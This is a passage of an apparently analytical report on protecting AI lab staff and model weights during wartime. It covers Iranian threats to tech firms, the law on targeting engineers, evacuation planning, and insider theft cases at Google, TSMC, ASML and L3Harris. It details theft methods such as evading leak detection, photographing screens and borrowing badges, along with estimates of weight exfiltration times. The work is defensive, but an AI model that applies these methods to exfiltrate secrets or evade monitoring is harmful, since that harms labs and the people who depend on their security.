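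On 31 March 2026, a month into the war with the United States and Israel, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies that they accused of helping to plan assassinations. According to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026), the companies were Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Intel, IBM, Oracle, Palantir, Cisco, Dell, HP, Tesla, Boeing, GE, JP Morgan and two Gulf companies, G42 and the Dubai cybersecurity firm Spire Solutions. The Guards told employees to "immediately distance themselves from their workplaces" and residents within a kilometre to evacuate. They threatened to hit one company's facility for every further assassination in Iran, starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day.

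Iran's Tasnim news agency had published an earlier list of company offices and infrastructure by 11 March under the title "Iran's New Targets", according to Adnkronos' *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran’s crosshairs* (2026). The list included roughly 30 locations, several in Dubai and Tel Aviv, according to Euronews' *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* (2026). Capacity's *Iran’s IRGC lists US tech firms as ‘potential targets’* (2026) cautioned that nobody had independently verified a formal military target list, and that such statements are sometimes symbolic.

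FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, published the best chronology of the following week, *The Islamic Republic of Iran Attacks U.S. and Allied Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

| Date | Event | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Missiles hit the headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecoms company that hosts AWS equipment | Bahrain confirmed a fire |
| 2 April | The Guards claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai | Dubai denied it; no independent confirmation by 10 April |
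| 3 April | The Guards threatened OpenAI's unfinished site in Abu Dhabi | A threat only |
| 6 April | A drone hit a building of the telecoms company du in Fujairah | FDD gives no casualties |
| 7 April | A missile hit an office building of the satellite company Thuraya in Sharjah | Two civilians injured; ceasefire later that day |

The Oracle claim remains unproven, but Dubai's denial doesn't settle it. Gizmodo reported that the investigative group Bellingcat had found that the UAE failed to acknowledge some successful Iranian strikes.

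The list of 18 companies did not include Batelco, du, Thuraya, Amazon or OpenAI. A lab not named on 31 March would have been wrong to assume it was safe. FDD records no deaths or injuries at any of the named companies, but that doesn't show the threat was a bluff, because the ceasefire came six days after the deadline and many offices in the region may already have been empty.

Employers had started emptying their offices in the first days of the war. *Nvidia, Amazon temporarily close Dubai offices, Google employees stranded amid US-Iran war* (Kolodny, Elias and Palmer) reports that Nvidia closed its Dubai office and Amazon told all its corporate staff in the Middle East to work remotely. Indian IT companies, including Tata Consultancy Services, which has about 9,000 employees in the region, told staff to stay indoors, according to Outlook Business' *TCS, Infosys, Others Scramble to Protect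 Staff in Gulf Countries*. After the March warning, Intel told Quartz that it was taking steps to protect its workers and sites. Some firms tightened security as far away as the United States, although the head of one security company acknowledged in Semafor's *Jittery tech firms boost security on Iran threats* (2026) that "there's only so much physical security you can add to stop a rocket".

### Scientists killed and an engineer abducted

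Israel's campaign against Iran's nuclear scientists in June 2025 is the clearest recent case of a state killing people for what they knew. *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Israeli analysts listed the 100 most important scientists, cut the list to about a dozen, and built a file on each man's work, movements and home. The first bombs hit homes in Tehran at about 3:21 a.m. on 13 June. Israel said it had killed 11 senior scientists by the end of the 12-day war.

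Attacking people at home also endangered those around them. Mekhennet and colleagues, working with Bellingcat, verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes. Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber was out when a strike on his home killed his 17-year-old son. Saber went to a relative's house about 200 miles from Tehran for his son's mourning ceremony, and Israel killed him there on the last day of the war. A lab that moves a threatened researcher should avoid sending them to their parents, because a family home is one of the first places an intelligence service would look.

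Israel also used social media during the war to threaten a much larger group of scientists with death if they worked on nuclear weapons, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. The institute expects Iran to recover slowly because probably only a few people knew how the most sensitive parts of its secret programme fitted together. Compartmentalisation protects a lab's methods from spies, but it also makes those few people more valuable targets. The delay caused by the deaths cannot be separated from the delay caused by the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in the same fortnight.

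The cases involving AI are much weaker evidence of deliberate targeting. The institute mentions a prominent AI expert who may have died because of an explosion in the building next door. He may be Majid Tajan Jari, an AI teacher and researcher who, according to an Instagram post by maedetech (2025), was killed in a missile attack on a civilian area of Tehran. Ali Ehsanian, an AI scientist who had worked for Iran's Defence Ministry, died in Nice in March 2026. Iran's Press TV blames Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, but French police call the case unsolved and have not ruled out murder, according to Israel Hayom (2026).

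The best-known abduction of a technology worker was probably unrelated to his work. On 7 October 2023, Hamas kidnapped 251 people, including Avinatan Or, an Nvidia electrical engineer taken from the Nova music festival (Scheer, 2025). Hamas released him on 13 October 2025. His parents said his captors had kept him alone in a tunnel, according to Channels TV. The reports of his release give no sign that anyone chose him for his job or questioned him about it.

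A lab can't use these cases to estimate how likely its own staff are to suffer the same harm. One abduction among about 6,000 employees, the number Nvidia had in Israel in March 2026, is statistically compatible with underlying rates from about 1 in 240,000 to 1 in 1,100. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because the calculation uses a company known to have had an engineer abducted and leaves out firms whose staff were all safe, which don't make the news.

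For ordinary staff, the risk to the general population is a better baseline. Mekhennet and colleagues cite an Israeli general's figure of 31 Israelis killed by Iran's strikes in June 2025. Given Israel's population of about 10 million, an employer with 6,000 people there would have had about a 2% chance of an employee being killed. A researcher whom a foreign state has singled out faces a far higher risk, but the public record doesn't show how many such people there are. It probably also omits most private threats, since a victim who gives in has good reason to stay silent.

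### When an engineer may lawfully be attacked

The Guards called the companies legitimate targets, but under the law of war a person's protection depends on what that person does. Civilians lose their protection from direct attack only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". No treaty defines direct participation, so lawyers usually start from non-binding guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 2009. Under that guidance, an act must meet three conditions to count as direct participation.

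- The act is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or property.
- It causes that harm directly, in one step, or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
- Its design is to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another.

Most of the disagreement is about the second condition. The ICRC counts identifying targets and sending tactical intelligence to attacking forces as direct participation, but normally excludes scientific research, weapons design and factory work. Whether someone's contribution is indispensable does not affect the classification. A lookout in an ambush participates directly even if the others could have managed without him, while a worker who makes the army's only ammunition does not.

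The military lawyer Michael Schmitt, who attended the ICRC's expert meetings, prefers to judge people by how critical their work is to using force against the enemy. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), he agrees that munitions workers keep their protection from attack, but argues that key scientists in a nuclear weapons programme may lose it. He leans towards considering Israel's attacks lawful, though he says he lacks the facts to be sure. He argues that a narrow rule protects people who are deeply involved in the fighting, and so leads the soldiers they endanger to hold the law in contempt.

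Most academic experts reject the idea that scientists take a direct part in hostilities, according to a separate post on Völkerrechtsblog. The main objection to Schmitt's test is that the attacker decides who is critical, and a government that wants to kill an enemy's best engineers will usually conclude that they are.

A footnote in the ICRC's text records that some experts doubted whether scientists should stay protected in extreme cases, such as that of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War, whose knowledge might have decided the outcome. A government convinced that advanced AI will decide a war could try to put a lab's researchers in that category. It would still have to meet the third condition, and Schmitt accepts that research that merely happens to be useful for a weapon is not enough.

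Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026) applies the ICRC's conditions to Palantir, whose Maven system helps the US military find targets. It argues that an engineer operating Maven in the campaign against Iran may be taking a direct part in hostilities, even without knowing which strikes will follow. Most Palantir employees, including those who build its general AI infrastructure, would remain protected from attack. The article also reports that Palantir's chief executive confirmed that the company's systems in the war included Anthropic's Claude. By the same reasoning, a researcher who trained Claude for general use would stay protected, but an engineer who adapted it for a unit choosing targets might not.

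| Work | ICRC's reading | Schmitt's wider reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sales or human resources | Protected | Protected |
| Training a general-purpose model | Protected | Protected, unless the purpose is a weapon |
| Designing targeting software for future wars | Normally protected | Disputed; depends on how critical the work is |
| Running or adjusting that software during a campaign | May lose protection if part of a specific operation | Likely to lose protection |
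| Sending target data to an attacking unit | Loses protection | Loses protection |

Schmitt argues that a scientist whom a government forces into weapons work can still count as a direct participant in hostilities, and so lose civilian protection from attack, because the test is the purpose of the act, not the person's willingness. A lab that gives in to a government's demand to adapt its model for targeting could therefore endanger the employees who do the work.

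An exemption from military service can also strengthen the legal case for targeting its holder. The late US Army lawyer Hays Parks, whom Schmitt quotes, suggested as a rule of thumb that a civilian is more likely to be a lawful target if the state exempted them because their work is worth more to the war effort than their service as a soldier. Parks had key weapons scientists in mind, and an exemption for keeping a bank's software running would hardly qualify. But if a lab seeks exemptions by telling the government that its researchers are vital to winning the war, it creates a document that an enemy could use to justify targeting them.

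*In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick et al., 2026) warns that an aggressive adversary may claim that staff who refine AI models for identifying targets are taking part in hostilities. It advises companies to state what they won't do for military customers and to teach employees how an enemy might interpret their public remarks. These measures are cheap and sensible, but they help only if the enemy cares whether staff are taking part in hostilities. They also don't protect staff in a building that is itself a lawful target, where an attacker may accept some civilian deaths if they are not excessive.

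### What threats and captivity expose

A researcher who is threatened will be more tempted to comply quietly if reporting the threat could mean losing access, and perhaps a promotion. The lab should promise in advance to protect the researcher's pay and position, move their family if necessary, and let staff report to someone outside their management chain. It can also issue a duress code, a second password that appears to work but opens nothing valuable and alerts the security team. Splitting keys between custodians limits what any one of them can surrender, but an attacker who doesn't know the keys are split may still hurt a custodian.

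The lab can't revoke what a captive remembers, but that knowledge loses value over time. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, then by the end of a captivity as long as Or's, a method from its start would need about eight times as much computing power as the best one available. The first few weeks are therefore the most dangerous for the lab. Staff should know beforehand that nobody expects them to endure violence to protect a secret, especially one the lab can replace.

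Employees can also put themselves at risk by revealing where they are. In March 2026, a Google Cloud executive grounded in Dubai wrote about it on LinkedIn while still there, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. The post was apparently harmless, but a lab should ask staff not to share their location until they have left the danger area.

### Moving people out

An evacuation has to start before the evidence for it is conclusive. Just before the war, several people told the Wall Street Journal that their employers had sent them nothing about the risk or contingency plans. The US State Department told Americans to "depart now" on 2 March, two days after the fighting began, when Dubai's airport was only starting to reopen. A lab that waits for official advice may have to evacuate its staff at the same time as everyone else.

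It is better to agree on triggers in peacetime. For example, when an embassy sends diplomats' families home, the lab could offer to move employees' families and any custodians who want to go. When airlines begin cancelling routes, it could close the office. Most alarms will be false. If moving 50 people and their families for two weeks costs $500,000 (an invented figure), and one alarm in ten precedes a war, the lab spends $5 million for each evacuation that turns out to be necessary. A company that spends hundreds of millions on training a model can afford this.

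Few people will leave without their families, so the plan needs to include seats, beds and travel documents for them. Nationality can also affect who is able to leave. In March many travellers from Qatar left through Saudi Arabia, but a security director said in HR Brew's *How multinational firms are supporting workers affected by the US-Israeli war* (2026) that someone without a Saudi visa might be unable to fly from Riyadh. AI labs recruit internationally, so they should check every employee's visas for each exit route and renew them before they expire.

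Staff also need a route out. Dubai's airport closed for two days, and on 6 March airlines were still cancelling nearly 47% of its flights, while none left Doha or Bahrain, according to HR Brew (2026). The security company Global Guardian drove clients from Dubai to the Omani border and put them on commercial flights from Muscat. By the fourth or fifth day those flights were crowded, and the company began to charter aircraft. It told HR Brew that it had moved more than 4,200 people out of several countries. The overland route depended on having a neighbour with open airspace. Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is with North Korea, so labs there would need to act earlier.

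No more than two of any five custodians should travel in the same car or plane. Before they leave, they should also deal with the key shares in the office safe. If three shares are already abroad, staff can destroy the local ones so that an enemy who enters the building will find none.

As in a call-up, work devices should stay behind. Evacuees can carry laptops that hold no weights, keys or research notes, because border guards may search the laptops and luggage can get lost. They also need important phone numbers on paper in case their devices stop working. In March 2026 Handala, a front for Iranian intelligence, remotely wiped more than 200,000 employee devices at the US medical company Stryker, according to FDD. A similar attack during an evacuation would leave people without tickets, maps or a way to call the office. An attacker who took over a lab's own remote-wipe system could do the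 same damage, so wiping more than a few devices at once should need two people's approval.

Access to the weights should end when a person leaves the secure office and resume only in another one. Staff can answer email or read papers from a hotel, and working from hotels let Amazon and Nvidia clear their offices quickly. But people can overhear conversations in hotels, and when several companies evacuate through one city, a spy knows which hotels to watch. If the lab hasn't prepared a second secure office, it should accept that sensitive work will stop. Long stays abroad can also create tax and work-permit problems, so someone has to track where everybody is.

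Some staff will refuse to leave. Evacuation is simplest for visitors and people on foreign assignments, but a local employee may have elderly parents, a partner with a job, or a duty to report to the army. According to HR Brew, companies may legally owe local hires less than people they have sent abroad. A lab would be unwise to rely on that distinction, since a local engineer may know just as much and would be easier for an enemy to reach. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was "100% in Israel" during the war, according to Calcalist's *Jensen Huang*, and moving 6,000 families abroad would have been unrealistic.

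For those who stay, the lab can pay for housing near a good shelter, suspend their access to the weights without penalty, and give them work they can do at home. If it needs people in the building, it should ask for volunteers and let them change their minds. Offers to leave should stay open, because someone who refuses on the first day may want to go after a week of sirens. Civilians who ignore an enemy's warning to evacuate keep their legal protection.

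## What court cases show about insiders at chip, defence and AI firms

Since July 2025, courts in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands have convicted six current or former engineers and one executive of taking technical secrets from chip, defence and AI companies. The ringleaders mostly wanted money or business, and none of the thieves took model weights. Their cases can still help a lab understand how trusted people get secrets out of well-defended companies and how long the thefts can go unnoticed.

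### Four thefts

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres that train its AI models, and gave him access to confidential material about the chips and systems inside them. In May 2022 he began copying files to a personal account. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which summarises the 2024 indictment, says that he changed the files' format to get past Google's leak-detection software. In June 2022 a Chinese startup offered to make him chief technology officer, at $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares, according to Dark Reading's *Google Engineer Steals AI Trade Secrets for Chinese Companies*. He later founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The US government counted 1,255 copied documents, an estimated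 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

In December 2023 Google's investigators noticed one upload, but Ding explained it away. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company, as Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reported. Security staff then checked surveillance footage. It showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024).

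A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires the thief to know or intend that a foreign government will benefit. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day for the thefts and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing.

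In a Taiwanese case, the ringleader had already left the company he stole from. Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before he joined the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, which sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. From August 2023 he persuaded two former colleagues, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, to open internal documents on their work laptops while he photographed the screens. He wanted to help Tokyo Electron win orders for TSMC's most advanced production lines, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's report, *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access to the database he wanted, so between May 2024 and June 2025 he used an unwitting colleague's login and sent photographs to Chen Li-ming.

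Some of the material concerned TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its newest. TSMC said in August 2025 that routine monitoring had detected unauthorised activity. Chen Li-ming received ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh six, Wu three and Ko two. The Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). A Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended ten-month sentence for destroying evidence, as Hsieh (2026) reports in *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*.

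In the Dutch case, the Russian engineer German Aksenov worked in the country's chip industry from 2015 to 2024, including at the chipmaker NXP and at ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, according to The Moscow Times' *Dutch Court Sentences Russian to 3 Years for Sharing Microchip Technology* (2025). For a year and a half he copied files from both companies' servers and passed them to Russia, according to Suriname Times' *Rus die spioneerde bij chipbedrijven ASML en NXP veroordeeld*. The court convicted him of breaking EU sanctions and of entering the companies' systems without permission. Computable reports that the Dutch intelligence service had described contact between him and a Russian intelligence employee.

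Aksenov denied the charges. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, and set the sentence lower because it lacked evidence that anyone had paid him (Vifflin, 2025, *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files*).

Peter Williams had the most power of the seven. He ran Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its closest allies. The tools exploit flaws in phones and software that the makers don't yet know about. Over three years he stole eight components and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His contracts with the broker included further payments for technical support.

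In October 2024 Trenchant learned from the FBI that a foreign broker had some of its tools. The company opened an internal investigation and gave Williams direct oversight of it. He kept stealing while he was meeting FBI agents about the case, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced to 87 months in prison in February 2026. A judge later ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million.

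| Case | Access | How long it lasted | What exposed or proved it | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Permitted | Uploads for almost a year, exposed after 19 months | A conference appearance in Beijing | One day short of a year |
| Chen Li-ming and three others, TSMC | Two had permission, one borrowed a login, the ringleader had left | Almost two years | Routine monitoring | Ten years |
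| Aksenov, ASML and NXP | An employee who went beyond his permission | A year and a half | Files at his home, and an intelligence report | Three years |
| Williams, Trenchant | Full | Three years | Stolen tools turned up with a broker | Seven years and three months |

Two of these thefts came to light because Ding needed investors and Williams's buyer needed customers, so the thief or the stolen goods appeared in public. A state that stole a model for its own use would need neither, and could run the weights in secret for years. Court records therefore tend to leave out the kind of thief that a frontier lab has most reason to fear. They also leave out cases that companies settled to avoid publicity, and there is no good way to estimate how many there are.

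The long durations may not carry over to weights either. A thief can take a few documents each month because each is useful on its own, but a thief who wants weights needs a complete copy, since half a model is nearly useless. On an ordinary fast connection, the transfer would take half an hour.

### How much war and state pressure had to do with it

Ding's case shows why the legal label is a poor guide to the cause of a theft. In June 2026 Chhabria wrote that the government had "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The dispute over economic espionage was about timing. Ding had uploaded the files by spring 2023, but the evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors argued that he could have planned this from the start.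 Chhabria concluded that by the autumn he had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The Chinese government still influenced Ding, even if nobody there recruited him. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* describes his application to a state-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to an international level. A government that rewards people for arriving with scarce skills doesn't have to approach anyone, so a counter-intelligence service has less to find. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding in October 2026.

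The TSMC ring looks like commercial spying. It would have benefited a supplier from Japan, which has friendly relations with Taiwan. Taiwanese prosecutors used the National Security Act because some of the files covered technology that the state classes as critical. This helps explain why Chen Li-ming got ten times Ding's sentence for a rather similar offence.

Williams's motive is harder to classify. Prosecutors said he wanted a better lifestyle, while his lawyer and family described depression and money troubles. High pay evidently wasn't enough to protect his employer, since he earned more than $2.25 million from his job during the years he stole. The sales brought him another $1.3 million.

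The war in Ukraine may have raised the price Williams was offered for the stolen hacking tools, though nobody has shown that it led him to sell them. *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes a post in which the broker, Operation Zero, announced that it was raising its payments for phone-hacking tools because of high demand. The broker also claims to work with the Russian government, and according to the US Treasury, it resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams's lawyer said prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the tools would reach a government. A lab should expect the same excuse from an employee who sells to a middleman.

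Aksenov's case has the strongest link to a state at war. The Dutch court said that sharing such technology can strengthen Russia's military and "has consequences for Ukraine" (Associated Press, 2025). The court cleared him of taking payment, so his motive may have been loyalty, friendship or pressure, but public reporting doesn't establish which.

A newer Taiwanese case might prove to be more clearly the work of a state. In July 2026, prosecutors charged four former TSMC employees with stealing technology for China, which *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) describes as the first prosecution of its kind on the island. Prosecutors accuse a former deputy manager of copying 21 confidential documents, and say the case grew out of an inquiry into a spy network linked to the Chinese military (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC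 manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). A court may reject these accusations, as Chhabria rejected the espionage charges against Ding.

In the three convictions with a fairly clear motive, the ringleader acted for gain and not under threat. Three cases are too few to show much about how common coercion is. Even if a quarter of such insiders acted under threat, three cases picked at random would include no coerced insider 42% of the time (0.75³). These cases also aren't a random sample, because someone who leaks a secret to protect a relative has good reason to keep quiet, as does the state that made the threat.

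### What would have stopped them

Each of the usual controls fits at least one of the cases well, and each has a case that it would have missed.

| Control | Where it would have helped most | Where it would have fallen short |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Williams, who could reach all of Trenchant's products | Chen Wei-chieh had no access and borrowed someone else's |
| Interfaces that don't allow copying | Williams and Aksenov, who moved files to portable drives | Chen Li-ming photographed screens |
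| Monitoring | The TSMC ring | Google noticed one of Ding's uploads and let him explain it |
| Two-person rule | Williams, if the second person didn't report to him | Wu and Ko could have approved each other's requests |
| Exit checks | Ding, who downloaded the files less than two weeks before he resigned | Chen Li-ming had already left |

**Weights and documents.** Controls on copying protect weights much better than documents because weights are much larger. If each of Ding's 14,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes, the whole collection would be 1.4 gigabytes, which a connection limited to one megabyte per second could send in about 23 minutes. The two-terabyte model in the earlier examples would take about 23 days. A lab that relies on such a limit leaves its research notes almost as exposed as before.

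Stealing model weights by photographing a screen is impractical. A screen of 5,000 characters can show about 2,500 bytes of a weights file, at two characters per byte, so photographing all two terabytes would take 800 million pictures, or about 25 years at one per second. But a single photograph can capture a training recipe, and no software on the laptop will detect the phone. The remedy is a room where people can't bring phones, and few enough documents that somebody notices who opens them.

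Of the methods in these cases, Williams's would need the least change to steal model weights. He had full access to the company's secure networks and copied the tools to a portable hard drive, and such a drive can hold a frontier model. From SL3 upwards, RAND's scale calls for software that lets staff use the weights without copying them. That restriction would have been awkward for Trenchant, whose developers had to work on the code itself, but most people at an AI lab only need the model's answers.

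Senior managers are a sensible place to start when cutting access. The head of a lab rarely needs to open the weights personally, and executives tend to accumulate permissions with each promotion. Williams became general manager partway through his thefts, so any review that came with the promotion failed to stop him.

Ding's colleague scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, and told Google that Ding had asked for the favour to make it look as though he was at work. Many other controls depend on badge records, but a log that shows two badges in a secure room does not prove that two people are inside. Automatic suspension after three days' absence would have failed too, because the scans would have kept Ding's access open throughout. People in a team that has lost half its members to reserve duty might agree to such a favour even more readily. Entry to the weights should require a fingerprint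 or a guard who recognises the person, and firms should tell staff in advance that lending a badge is a serious matter.

Google's monitoring flagged an upload before Ding left, but the follow-up failed. Ding had used a personal Google account throughout, so an investigator who searched for other transfers to it might have found the 2022 uploads. Asking a manager to confirm Ding's explanation would have taken a few minutes. A lab can make both checks automatic for anyone who works with weights or training methods, however plausible the person sounds.

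The person investigating a theft must be someone who could not have committed it. Trenchant put Peter Williams, who had full access to the stolen tools, in charge of its inquiry, and the company fired one of his subordinates. Prosecutors said that Williams stood by while the employee took the blame, although Williams's lawyer maintained that the company had fired the employee for other misconduct. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) describes his earlier career in Australia's signals intelligence agency, which must have made him look like a good choice to lead the inquiry.

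A lab in wartime could easily repeat this mistake. With several custodians away, the only people who understand the systems well enough to investigate may be those with access to the weights. The lab should arrange for an outside firm, or staff in another country, to take over such investigations, and agree the terms in advance.

When employees leave, companies usually close their accounts and collect their laptops. In Ding's case, it would have been more useful to review a year or more of his activity on the day he resigned. The review should also cover people who leave for the army, because a call-up gives no time for an exit interview. None of this would have stopped Chen Li-ming, who no longer had an account to close. He used his friends' accounts, and the meetings took place in restaurants and private homes, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026).

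That was possible partly because he still had an ordinary business reason to talk to TSMC. A lab has the same kind of relationship with its cloud provider, chip supplier and contractors, all of which hire its former employees. The lab can tell staff that a friend who has moved to a supplier has lost the right to see internal documents, and give them an easy way to report a request without accusing anyone. Because a supplier's staff may destroy evidence, as the Tokyo Electron employee was convicted of doing, supply contracts can require the other company to preserve its records once the lab suspects a leak.

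The SL5 draft would require custodians' background checks to be repeated every 13 months. At least one check would have fallen within each of the three longest thefts, but it might not have found anything. Ding hid two outside jobs from Google, and a search of company registers or conference programmes might have revealed one. Williams bought watches, jewellery and a $1.5 million house, but he could plausibly have afforded them on his salary.

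### Vetting by nationality and family ties

After the Ding and Aksenov cases, a lab may want to keep nationals of rival states, or people with relatives there, away from its weights. A serious argument for such a rule is that an honest employee with parents in Russia or China is open to a kind of pressure that a colleague with parents in Ohio mostly isn't, and no interview about character will detect a threat that nobody has made yet. RAND's account of Russian threats to the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers shows that states do use this method. Supporters can also point to two of the four cases here, in which the thief was a citizen of the country where the secrets went or were meant to go.

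Only two of the seven people match, so counting people gives a different impression from counting cases. The four men in Taiwan took secrets to benefit a Japanese company's local business. Williams, an Australian who had worked for an allied intelligence agency, sold to Russia. A nationality rule would have let him through, and a rule about family ties might have too.

Even two in seven may overstate the connection, since investigators find more crime where they look harder. The FBI watched Anming Hu, a Chinese-born nanotechnology expert, for two years after he refused its request to spy for the United States. A jury deadlocked on all six charges, and a judge then acquitted him, finding no evidence that Hu had meant to deceive NASA, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. In April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that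 prosecutors wouldn't have charged Ding if the case had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still upheld the theft convictions and rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

The main question is how much more likely a person with close relatives in a rival state is to become an insider, and nobody has a good figure. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees have such relatives. Each of the other 800 has a one-in-1,000 chance of stealing something in a given year, and each of the 200 is twice as likely to. The lab should then expect 1.2 thefts a year, 0.8 from the larger group and 0.4 from the smaller. Removing the 200 would prevent 0.4 thefts a year, but the lab would lose a fifth of its staff. Better controls that halve everyone's chance of success would prevent 0.6 without removing anyone.

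Exclusion prevents more thefts than those controls only if people with ties are more than four times as likely to steal as their colleagues. That threshold depends on the size of the excluded group and the share of thefts the controls stop, but not on the invented one-in-1,000 rate. If the controls stopped only a fifth of thefts, exclusion would match them even if both groups were equally likely to steal, because removing any 200 employees, a fifth of the total, would prevent a fifth of thefts.

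The law limits a lab's freedom to exclude staff by national origin. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars most employers from discriminating on that basis, with an exception for certain jobs under government security programmes. Export rules can separately require a licence before a foreign national sees some kinds of technology. A lab that imposes its own ban without such a rule requiring it will find the ban hard to defend when milder measures work as well. It would also lose good researchers to competitors, including people who left a hostile state because they opposed its government and may be better than their colleagues at recognising its methods.

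Even so, staff could be coerced through their families, which I think is the strongest reason to ask about family at all. A lab can ask without excluding anybody. It can ask every custodian, whatever their passport, whether someone could put pressure on them through a person they care about. If the answer is yes, the lab should offer the same help it would give someone who had already been threatened, and should also require approval that only a second custodian in another country can give. The lab also has to keep its promise that nobody will lose their post for answering honestly, because once it breaks that promise, the answers will be worthless.

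If a lab near a front line barred anyone whose relatives the enemy could threaten, it would lose most of its local staff, who are the people who know how to run the site. Most local employees in Kyiv, Taipei or Tel Aviv have relatives within reach of enemy missiles, and some have family in territory the other side controls or might soon control.

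## What governments can demand from a lab and its staff

The government of the country where an engineer works can often lawfully demand what a foreign spy might try to extort by threatening the engineer's parents, and the engineer may commit a crime by refusing. The host state, where the site is, has police and soldiers nearby. The home state, where the company has its headquarters, can put pressure on the people who run it. A new regime that takes power through a coup or an invasion may ignore whatever the host and home states had agreed with the lab.

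### What host states may do in an emergency

Israel, Taiwan and South Korea are democracies with working courts, and all three give their governments broad emergency powers.

Israel has been in a declared state of emergency since 1948. Under its Basic Law on the government, the cabinet can issue emergency regulations that "alter any law" for up to three months, or longer if parliament agrees. The regulations can't stop people from going to court, punish them retroactively or violate human dignity. Taiwan's constitution lets the president issue emergency decrees and "take all necessary measures" against an imminent danger to the state. The president must submit each decree to the legislature within ten days, and a rejected decree lapses. South Korea's president can declare martial law, which the National Assembly can end by majority vote.

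More specific laws cover property and travel.

| Country | Property and labour | Leaving the country |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | The army can call up registered private equipment; the government can order people in essential enterprises to keep working | The interior minister can bar someone whose departure might harm state security |
| Taiwan | Agencies prepare in peacetime to requisition goods and facilities, and can do so once the president orders mobilisation | Staff on some state-funded critical technology need approval to visit mainland China, even for a time after leaving the job |
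| South Korea | A martial-law commander can requisition goods and forbid the removal of anything the army could use | Men aged 25 or over who haven't done their military service need permission to travel abroad |

Legislators wrote most of the property rules with lorries, bulldozers and fuel in mind. A lab's lawyers could argue that a file of model weights isn't "equipment", but an official who requisitions the server gets the file too. The Korean rule could also stop a lab from evacuating its AI chips, which an army could use.

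Governments can give companies orders without taking anything. In December 2023 Israel passed a temporary wartime law that lets security officials give binding instructions to hosting and digital-service companies facing a severe cyberattack. The instructions are meant to stop the attack, but a company that follows them may have to explain to officials how its network is built.

A state can also confine people because of what they know. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, served 18 years in prison for revealing details of the country's nuclear programme. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving Israel and repeatedly renewed the ban. An AI researcher who has broken no law is in a very different position, but the regulation behind the ban depends on the harm a departure might cause and doesn't require a conviction. It could therefore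 cover AI researchers if Israel decided that training methods were military secrets.

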